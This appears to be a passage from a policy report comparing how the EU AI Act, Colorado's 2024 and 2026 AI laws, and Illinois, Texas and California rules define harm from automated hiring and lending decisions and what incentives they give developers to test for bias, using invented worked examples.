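Under Article 6(3), a system with a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The developer doesn't have to measure that risk either. The exemption applies if the system is intended to do any one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
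3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The one exception is that a system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

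Here is how three invented hiring tools would probably fare:

| Tool | Possible exemption | Profiling? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job | None | Yes | High-risk |
| Copies dates, degrees and job titles from résumés into a standard form | Narrow procedural task | Probably not | Exempt |
| Writes a paragraph on each applicant's strengths for the recruiter | Preparatory task | Probably | High-risk |

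The third tool is the hardest to classify. It is probably profiling, because it has to evaluate an applicant to pick out their strengths. If it only shortened each résumé, it would be much like the second tool.

An exempt tool can still do harm. Suppose the copying tool omits a degree from 300 of 10,000 résumés. Recruiters would see those applicants as less qualified than they are, but the tool would still be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool, by contrast, would be high-risk even if all its predictions were right.

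The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these distinctions, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted one.

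The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). A developer that disagrees with an example in the guidelines will therefore need a good written argument.

### What a developer must do

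Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The developer must:

1. identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate those risks, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse;
3. look for further risks in data from the system's use after sale;
4. adopt measures that deal with what it has found.

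A developer should first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then control any risk that remains, and also give users the information and training they need. This duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the developer doesn't have to consider whether employers should use software to rank applicants at all.

The developer must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. This prevents the developer from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but the developer can still choose an easy one. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, a developer that chose to test at the median score would pass its own test because the women's impact ratio there was 1, even though the ratio was 0.33 at the cut-off for the top 10%.

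However, the thresholds have to be appropriate to the system's purpose. If the vendor sells the tool for picking the top 10% of applicants, an official could insist on a test at that cut-off. Officials in New York City can't require this because the city's rule fixes the median as the measure for any tool that scores applicants.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must examine the data for biases likely to endanger people, damage their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and reduce any it finds. EU law forbids employers from discriminating by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation as well as by sex and ethnicity, so this examination should be much broader than New York's.

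Testing for ethnic bias, though, requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive and usually forbids companies to process. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended that permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amendments, explains that a deployer's actions can cause bias too. A company using this permission must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

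The change could matter a good deal in hiring, because an employer may now use sensitive data to check its own results for ethnic bias. It may not pass that data to anyone else, so it could probably send the vendor only summary figures, such as selection rates. Employers don't have to check, and they will still lack any data that applicants never gave.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, the developer must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The choice of measure matters here too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would do a job well. A tool that rejected everyone would be right about 900 of them, or 90%. A tool that recommended 80 of the good applicants and 70 of the others would be right about 910, or 91%. The second tool is far more useful, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would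 see little difference between them.

The developer must also design the system so that it logs events automatically and people can oversee it, run a quality management system, and write technical documentation. If the developer later has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The Act thus requires developers both to look for problems and to fix them, whereas New York's law requires only looking for them. Coglianese and Lazer thought most firms would need both requirements.

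### Where the text leaves the level open

The high-risk rules contain some exact numbers. The developer must keep its documentation for ten years and its logs for at least six months, and two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. None of these numbers is a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. On performance, the Act uses phrases like these:

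| Subject | Standard in the Act | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | "judged to be acceptable" | How many wrongful rejections are too many |
| Testing | Thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Which metric and pass mark to use |
| Data | "sufficiently representative" | How large each group in the data must be |
| Accuracy | "appropriate level" | Which errors count, and how many are tolerable |
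| Resistance to errors and faults | "as resilient as possible" | How much to spend on rare failures |
| Human oversight | "commensurate with the risks" | How closely people must check the output |

The Act doesn't say who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but before sale it will usually be the developer. Lawmakers had a good reason not to set a single threshold, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that assigns pupils to reading groups could be disastrous in one that sends out ambulances. But they could have set different thresholds for different uses, or required developers to publish the ones they chose. Under the current rules, two vendors could sell similar hiring tools with very different thresholds and both declare that they comply.

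### Who writes the standards?

The Act relies on harmonised standards to make its requirements more specific. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning officials assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Developers may use other methods, but must then show that those methods are good enough.

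Only one standard seems to give developers a presumption of conformity with the Act so far. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission had it listed. Quality management is how a company organises its work, such as who approves a change and how staff keep records. A developer can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its testing procedures, but not for its choice of tests and pass marks.

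The standards closer to the AI system are further from completion. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May. A draft on cybersecurity went out for comment the same month and is due for publication in January 2027, according to the standards catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging, is due on 30 May 2027. The Commission listed the quality management standard about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If it takes as long to list the logging standard, developers will have only about three months to use that standard before the first deadline.

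To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then address any comments in the next version. A serious objection to a bias test could therefore go unanswered in the first version, which developers would build their processes around.

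Even finished standards may not set numerical thresholds. The quality management and logging standards cover every sector, including hiring, policing and power grids, so they can hardly set one acceptable error rate. They are more likely to describe how a developer should choose and justify a threshold. If standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission may write "common specifications" with a similar legal effect.

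### Conformity assessment

Before sale, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring tools and all other Annex III uses except biometrics, the developer checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

A developer of a biometric system may also check its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Annex I products go through the procedure in their own safety laws, so an outside body will often check the AI in a medical device along with the rest of the device.

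Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the people who built a system usually know its weak points. But the developer of a hiring tool chooses the metric, sets the pass mark, runs the test and declares the result. National authorities can demand the documentation and logs, but a false declaration is a serious legal risk only if somebody checks. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that some countries were late in setting up those authorities. The Commission can require outside assessment for the other Annex III uses if self-assessment works badly.

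A substantial modification after sale requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, the developer can avoid a new one by describing the expected changes in the first assessment.

### The deployer's own assessment

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This is separate from the conformity assessment of the product and covers the deployer's own use of it. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who will oversee it, which groups it may affect and what harm they could suffer. It also explains what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority.

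The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool must do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer with the same tool doesn't have to. The assessment doesn't require new testing. The deployer can rely on the developer's information, and the Act sets no result that would stop the deployer from using the tool. The assessment might persuade the council to choose a different tool, but only if the council does it honestly and carefully.

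Private employers have other duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, tell workers and applicants about it, and stop using it if they have reason to believe it poses a serious risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and representative.

### The new dates and the new bans

All high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the late standards as the main reason. Parliament and the Council rejected tying the dates to the standards being ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas.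 The Annex III duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing, unless lawmakers change the dates again.

Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban if it intends its system to generate such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate the material without significant technical changes to the system. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

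The developer of an ordinary image generator thus has good reason to test it now. The developer could give the system thousands of prompts, including common tricks for getting around its filters, and count the prohibited images. The Digital Omnibus describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If 2 of 10,000 attempts succeed, the developer still has to guess whether that is low enough. Even so, the ban names a specific output that a tester can look for, and the remedies are changes to the system, such as cleaning the training data or blocking certain outputs, rather than documents.

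### What the Act rewards

A developer can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by how it describes its product, because classification depends on the product's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the developer says in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers are responsible for describing this purpose clearly.

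Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant that can also rank résumés, but advertises it for drafting emails and forbids its use in hiring. If an employer used it to rank applicants anyway, the employer would legally become the provider and take on the developer's duties. The original company wouldn't have to hand over its documentation, provided that it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Such a disclaimer can improve safety by keeping people from using an unsuitable tool, but if customers ignore it, the duty to test passes to a company that may know very little about the model.

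A developer that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasoning, register the system in the EU database and show the reasoning to officials who ask for it. Because each claim leaves a record, the Act avoids part of New York's problem of null compliance. The problem remains when a developer says its product has no Annex III purpose at all, because it then doesn't have to register.

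A developer may also benefit from selling early. The duties don't apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that sells one unit before that date may keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were sold early.

This rule could discourage repairs. In 2028, for example, a vendor might discover that its old résumé tool disadvantages women by deducting points for employment gaps. Removing the deduction might count as a significant change in design, which would require the vendor to bring the whole tool into line with the Act. Leaving the tool alone would keep it exempt from the Act, though not from discrimination law. The Act doesn't define a significant change in design, and the Commission could help by clarifying that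 a repair that only reduces harm doesn't count. But most software changes often enough that few vendors could leave a product unchanged for long.

Whether to build tests now or wait for the standards depends partly on how finished the product is. Suppose a vendor sees a 40% chance that a later standard will force it to spend €20,000 on redoing its bias test. Testing early then adds an expected €8,000 to its costs. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of finding a fault that would cost €10,000 to repair during development but €100,000 after launch:

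expected saving = 0.2 × (€100,000 − €10,000) = €18,000

The vendor should test early. Once it has launched the product, most of the saving from early testing is gone, and it will be tempted to wait. Postponing the duties probably encouraged vendors with finished products to delay testing, but it also gave those still designing a system more time to build in tests.

### Evidence on classification and cost

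Developers don't have to classify their systems under the Act until December 2027, so it is too early to count how many will be high-risk.

There is also little evidence on cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. This is a forecast, not a record of what companies have paid. If it is about right, a vendor with 100 customers could recover the higher figure by charging each one €404, while a company that built a tool for its own use would bear the whole cost. The Act lets smaller companies use simplified documentation, which may narrow that difference.

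Until the duties apply, surveys can record only how companies are preparing. The EU database may provide the first evidence of what they do, because it will show how many developers register hiring tools as high-risk and how many claim an exemption. It won't show whether the tools have become less biased. Researchers would need test results from before and after December 2027 to measure that, but the Act requires developers only to give their technical documentation to the authorities, not to publish it.

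## Why did Colorado drop its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination?

According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), Colorado's 2024 AI law was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Within a month of its signing, the governor, the attorney general and the senator who introduced it had said they wanted to revise it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but doesn't require them to look for discrimination in those decisions. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to them.

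### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that came from using AI and disadvantaged people because of a protected characteristic. The law listed twelve characteristics, including age, disability, race, sex and limited English, whereas New York City's audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. The definition contained no impact ratio or other number. The word "unlawful" apparently meant that a gap between groups counted as discrimination only if another rule made it illegal.

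The law's main duties applied to an AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision significantly affected whether, or on what terms, someone got a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal help or an essential government service. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by giving a tool's score a weight of 40% and a recruiter's rating 45%. In Colorado, that score would still have been a substantial factor because it could change who got the job.

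Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer also had to give deployers documents on the system's training data, its limitations and how the developer had evaluated it for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management programme and, every year, complete an impact assessment of each system and check that it wasn't causing discrimination. Some businesses with fewer than 50 employees didn't have to run the programme or write the assessments.

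The impact assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe what the deployer had done about them. It also had to list "any metrics" the deployer used to evaluate the system, but the law didn't require any particular metric.

A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. A developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers after its own tests or a credible report from a deployer revealed a problem. The attorney general could demand the impact assessments, but the public couldn't obtain them through the state's open records law.

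### A harm defined by results and a defence based on process

The law defined discrimination by its results, but a company could best protect itself by documenting its process. In a suit by the attorney general, the court had to presume reasonable care if the company had met the law's other duties and any rules the attorney general had made. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, but would have had to explain why a company with complete assessments had still been careless.

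The law also required a deployer's risk programme to be reasonable in light of a general framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These frameworks describe how an organisation should look for and manage risks, but they don't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

A company that followed a recognised framework had a further defence if it discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and then cured it. This defence rewarded safety work because a company had to fix the violation to use it. The presumption was easier to earn with paperwork, and it would have encouraged courts to accept policies as proof of fair treatment, as Edelman found judges had done under civil rights law.

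### How the law lost its support

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but objected that it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", as Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports. Polis thought discrimination law generally focused on intentional conduct, but disparate impact law has applied to unintentional discrimination in hiring for decades, so that part of the bill was less unusual than he suggested. The bigger change was requiring companies to look for such discrimination before anyone sued.

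A week later, organisations representing thousands of Colorado companies told Polis that lawmakers had not addressed most of their concerns. In their letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), posted by the lenders' trade body AFSA, they predicted harm to businesses of all sizes and to AI startups.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the AI company's lawsuit, recounts what happened next. In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other politicians asked lawmakers to postpone the law until January 2027. Lawmakers considered repealing most of it at a special session in August but agreed only to move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That month, Weiser called the law "really problematic". In December, President Trump criticised it in an executive order on state AI laws. A working group convened by Polis proposed a replacement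 on 17 March 2026 that dropped the duty to reduce discrimination.

xAI sued on 9 April, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side two weeks later. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. The lawsuit may have put pressure on lawmakers to act before their session ended, but it can't have been the origin of the decision to drop the duty, which the working group had proposed three weeks before xAI sued.

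### Was "algorithmic discrimination" too vague?

xAI brought six constitutional claims, including one that the law forced it to change what its chatbot Grok says. Its vagueness claim bears most directly on how a law should define harm. Under the test that xAI cites, a law is too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

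The complaint lists questions that the definition left open. The law protected people on the basis of "actual or perceived" characteristics, but didn't specify whose perception mattered. It exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "redress historical discrimination", but didn't specify how far back the history went. It also left "reasonable care" undefined. xAI argues that "substantial factor" covers nearly every use of AI, because the term included any AI-generated content used as a basis for a consequential decision.

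Some of these objections are weaker than others. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" to drivers and doctors without a statutory definition, although many earlier cases guide them, and an AI developer would have had almost none. xAI argues in its complaint that federal laws already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same areas. If companies can follow those laws, they should be able to work out much of what "unlawful" means in Colorado's law.

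The claim is stronger where no other law settles the matter. For example, if a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants with limited English, and no other law forbids this, it is hard to tell what would make the difference "unlawful". The attorney general could have answered such questions in rules, but xAI objects to leaving so much to the official who enforces the law. No court has ruled on the claim.

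The Justice Department (2026) made a different argument, based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicted that deployers would adjust their systems to eliminate disparities between groups.

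A company afraid of being sued might well have treated applicants differently by group, for example by adding points to the scores of a disadvantaged group. But it could also have removed a faulty input for everyone, which would have kept the same rule for all applicants. The law didn't require equal results or any particular fix.

### The cases for and against the lost duties

Consumer Reports backed the 2024 law as a baseline of accountability for decisions about housing, loans, jobs and medical care, and urged lawmakers to strengthen it before it took effect. The best argument for the duties Colorado dropped is that a rejected borrower sees only one decision, while the lender has thousands and can compare groups. The 2024 law required the lender to make that comparison, or a similar one, and report what it found.

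Besides the cost to startups, the law's opponents warned of a patchwork of state rules. xAI adds that Colorado had cited no evidence of discrimination by AI systems and already had laws against discrimination. Those laws let victims sue, but they don't generally require a company to check its software before anyone complains. The industry's best argument is probably that a company could complete every assessment and still not know whether its system was fair enough, because neither the legislature nor the attorney general had set a standard it could test against.

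Consumer groups have since turned to the rules under the new law. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups welcomed the attorney general's use of the power to write those rules.

### What the replacement requires

The 2026 law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a consequential decision. It no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination, and it drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

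The Colorado General Assembly still requires developers to provide documentation, but the list is shorter. Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it and review its decisions. They must also tell deployers about important updates. The 2024 law covered risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", but the new one covers only known risks and limitations. A developer that doesn't test for bias will therefore have less to disclose, which makes the "deliberate ignorance" described in *Null Compliance* more attractive.

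Deployers must give notice before they use a covered system and, after an adverse decision, explain the system's role in it. They must then offer "meaningful human review" to anyone who asks, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

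A violation of the new law is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act. Violations of the 2024 law came under the same act, with a penalty of $20,000 according to xAI's complaint. But until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible. The attorney general can skip this grace period if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In the compliance inequality, the expected penalty for a first, unknowing violation is close to zero, because the company can wait for the notice and comply then. The legislature also gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

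Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, data correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The attorney general's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. Byte Back reports that the draft sets detailed standards for deciding when a system "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The law firm Seyfarth thinks the draft would create more work for companies than the law's text suggests (*Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws*, 2026).

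### A lender and its vendor under both laws

A hypothetical lender with 400 employees buys credit scores from a vendor. The example uses a nonbank lender because the 2024 law exempted banks whose examiners already applied equivalent rules. The vendor's model deducts points from applicants who have no current employer, which lowers pensioners' scores even though they repay their loans as reliably as workers do. The lender approves 60% of applicants under 65 and 42% of those over 65, an impact ratio of 0.7.

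| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty on bias | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | None in this law |
| Vendor's documents | Include how it tested for discrimination and what it did about it | Intended uses, types of data, known limitations, instructions |
| Vendor finds the problem | Tells the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days | Tells customers about the known limitation |
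| Lender's checks | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly check for discrimination | None required |
| Lender finds the problem | Tells the attorney general within 90 days | No report required |
| Rejected applicant | Reasons, data correction, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation, data correction, human review if commercially reasonable |

The lender knows its applicants' ages, so it could find the gap in its own records. The 2024 law's yearly check would have given it a reason to look. Lending law would have determined whether the gap was unlawful, but the lender would at least have had to consider it.

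Under the 2026 law, the pensioners have to discover the problem one at a time. A rejected pensioner can correct wrong data, but here the data are right and the fault is in how the model uses them. The law doesn't require lenders to correct scores or predictions. Human review could help, because a reviewer who sees a pension statement might approve the loan.

Suppose 1,000 pensioners apply and the lender rejects 580 of them. At the younger applicants' approval rate, it would have rejected 400. If 30 of the rejected pensioners ask for a review and half succeed, 15 more get loans, leaving a shortfall of 165. Removing the deduction might eliminate the whole shortfall, but someone reviewing a single application is unlikely to see the pattern.

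Whether the vendor would test for such faults depends on what it expects to save. Suppose a thorough bias test costs $40,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would cost $30,000 to repair. If the vendor leaves the fault in place, it can expect discrimination claims to cost it $50,000 under either law. Under the 2024 law it also faces a 10% chance of a successful case by the attorney general over 100 violations at $20,000 each:

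0.1 × 100 × $20,000 = $200,000

The expected return from testing is then:

0.2 × (liability avoided − $30,000)

| | Liability avoided | Expected return | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law, without the presumption | $250,000 | $44,000 | Yes |
| 2024 law, if paperwork halves the attorney general's chance of success | $150,000 | $24,000 | No |
| 2026 law | $50,000 | $4,000 | No |

The amounts are invented, but most plausible figures would put the rows in the same order. A duty of care gives the vendor more reason to test than a duty to disclose does, but a presumption that the vendor can earn with documents weakens that reason. Under the 2024 law, the vendor would have needed some kind of test to describe to its customers. Because the law set no measure or pass mark, a much cheaper test might have been enough.

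The 2026 law's relative-fault rule for discrimination lawsuits gives the lender and vendor some reason to test. Their contract can't make the lender pay the vendor's share of the liability, unless the lender used the score in a way the vendor hadn't intended. A lender that had tested the score could show that the fault was in the model, but the test might also show that the lender knew about the problem and kept using the score.

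### Neither law has been enforced

Polis signed the replacement before the 2024 law was due to start, but the new law delays the repeal until 1 January 2027. The old duties therefore seem to have been in effect since 30 June 2026, though the state couldn't enforce them. A federal court order of 27 April in the xAI case barred enforcement, and Weiser had confirmed that he wouldn't enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

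The order also covers the replacement law. It bars the attorney general from acting on any company's violations, not just xAI's, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to make that request after the attorney general adopts final rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 20 December and the court ruled on 17 March, companies could ignore the new law until the end of March without risking a penalty under it.

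The effect of Colorado's duty of care on companies' conduct is therefore unknown. Some companies may have tested their systems or written assessments while they waited for the law to start, but that would show only how they prepared for a law that officials kept promising to change. The attorney general must report every year from January 2028 on the number of cases brought and cure periods offered under the new law. The report doesn't have to cover whether lenders' or employers' decisions have become less discriminatory, and companies don't have to collect the figures that would show it.

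## What counts as harm in other US laws on automated decisions?

Suppose an employer's résumé tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. Nobody meant to disadvantage women, and another vendor sells an equally accurate tool with a ratio of 0.9. Whether the employer has broken a state law on AI depends on the state. The test in Illinois is the tool's effect, while in Texas it is the intent behind the tool. In California and Connecticut, a court can consider whether the employer tested the tool and how it responded to the results.

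### Discriminatory effect

Illinois's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected characteristic. It covers decisions on recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

The act doesn't specify how large an effect has to be. It also doesn't mention a defence for tools that predict job performance, so a court may have to decide whether the employer could justify its 0.7 that way. It is also unclear whom the act protects. The act covers hiring but forbids discrimination against "employees", and the definition it uses includes applicants for apprenticeships but not other job applicants. A court would probably read "employees" broadly, since a hiring rule that protected almost no applicants would make little sense.

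Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Anyone with access to the model can check for zip codes, so a vendor's easiest response is to delete them. Deleting them is safety work if they were causing a gap in results between groups. But the model may get much the same information from an applicant's school or commuting distance, so a vendor would need to compare results before and after to know whether the deletion had helped.

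Under an effect test, an employer can be liable for a gap it didn't know about. An employer that is willing to change tools should test its current one for a gap, because more rejected women could complain with every month of use. But an employer that would keep the tool anyway has a reason not to test it, since a written result of 0.7 would make a complaint easier to prove.

Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The state's Department of Human Rights is supposed to write rules on when and how to do so. It published a detailed draft but had postponed the rulemaking as of 16 June 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation reports. The duty already applies, so employers have to work out for themselves what counts as adequate notice.

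### Intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on the same day as the Illinois law. It forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, and a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The employer with the 0.7 tool therefore hasn't violated it. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, so this part of the act changes little.

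The act's sponsor, Capriglione, first proposed a different test. His earlier bill, also titled *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a deployed system creates unlawful discrimination. In March 2025 he replaced it with a bill that takes what Fisher Phillips calls a "soft-touch" approach.

Under the Texas act, a developer gains little by measuring impact ratios and would do better to record a legitimate purpose for each input. If the attorney general investigates, the developer may have to hand over "any metrics" it uses to evaluate the system's performance, but not bias metrics it never calculated. If it recorded a ratio of 0.7 and decided to change nothing, that record might even help show intent, because under the act disparate impact is only insufficient on its own.

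The act does reward testing, because a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through testing, feedback or, if it follows a recognised risk framework, internal review. Unlike the similar defence in Colorado's 2024 law, this defence doesn't require the company to cure the violation. It is poorly suited to the discrimination rule, which depends on intent, because a company seldom needs a test to know what it intended. It might help a vendor that discovers one of its engineers deliberately set the model to score women lower.

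Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that couldn't. The attorney general can demand documents only after a complaint through a website for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected job applicant could trigger an investigation.

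The women in the example have a better claim under older Texas employment law. An employer is liable for a practice that causes a disparate impact unless it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* (2026). A complainant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, but can challenge the whole decision process if its parts can't be separated, as FindLaw's *Texas Labor Code* shows. This exception could help when a recruiter has mixed the tool's scores with personal impressions. So an employer in Texas still has a reason to test, even though the AI act doesn't provide one.

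HB 149 also overrides local rules on AI, so Houston or Austin couldn't adopt a bias audit law like New York City's.

### Testing as evidence

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) prohibits employers from using a system that discriminates, subject to any available defence. Anti-bias testing, or "the lack of evidence" of it, is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence. The quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them are also relevant.

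California's rules don't require employers to test their tools for bias, but an employer that doesn't test gives its opponents an argument. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025), the employment lawyer David Walton calls this "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". Walton also asks how an employer can audit a tool without asking applicants about traits such as race. This objection is weaker in California because the same rules require employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application, though applicants can decline to answer.

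The rules also give employers less reason to avoid finding out their impact ratio. Employers must keep automated-decision data for four years, including the system's outputs and any data used to customise the system for the employer. A complainant's expert may later be able to calculate the ratio from those records, even if the employer never did.

California's rules cover any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about employment, including software that targets job advertisements, so an employer can't easily avoid them by giving a tool's score less weight, as it can in New York. The rules also treat an employer's agents as employers, and an agent is anyone who carries out a traditional employer function, such as screening, on the employer's behalf. A vendor that screens applicants for its clients may therefore be an agent, while one that only licenses software has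 a stronger argument that it isn't. The council left the legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should face, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

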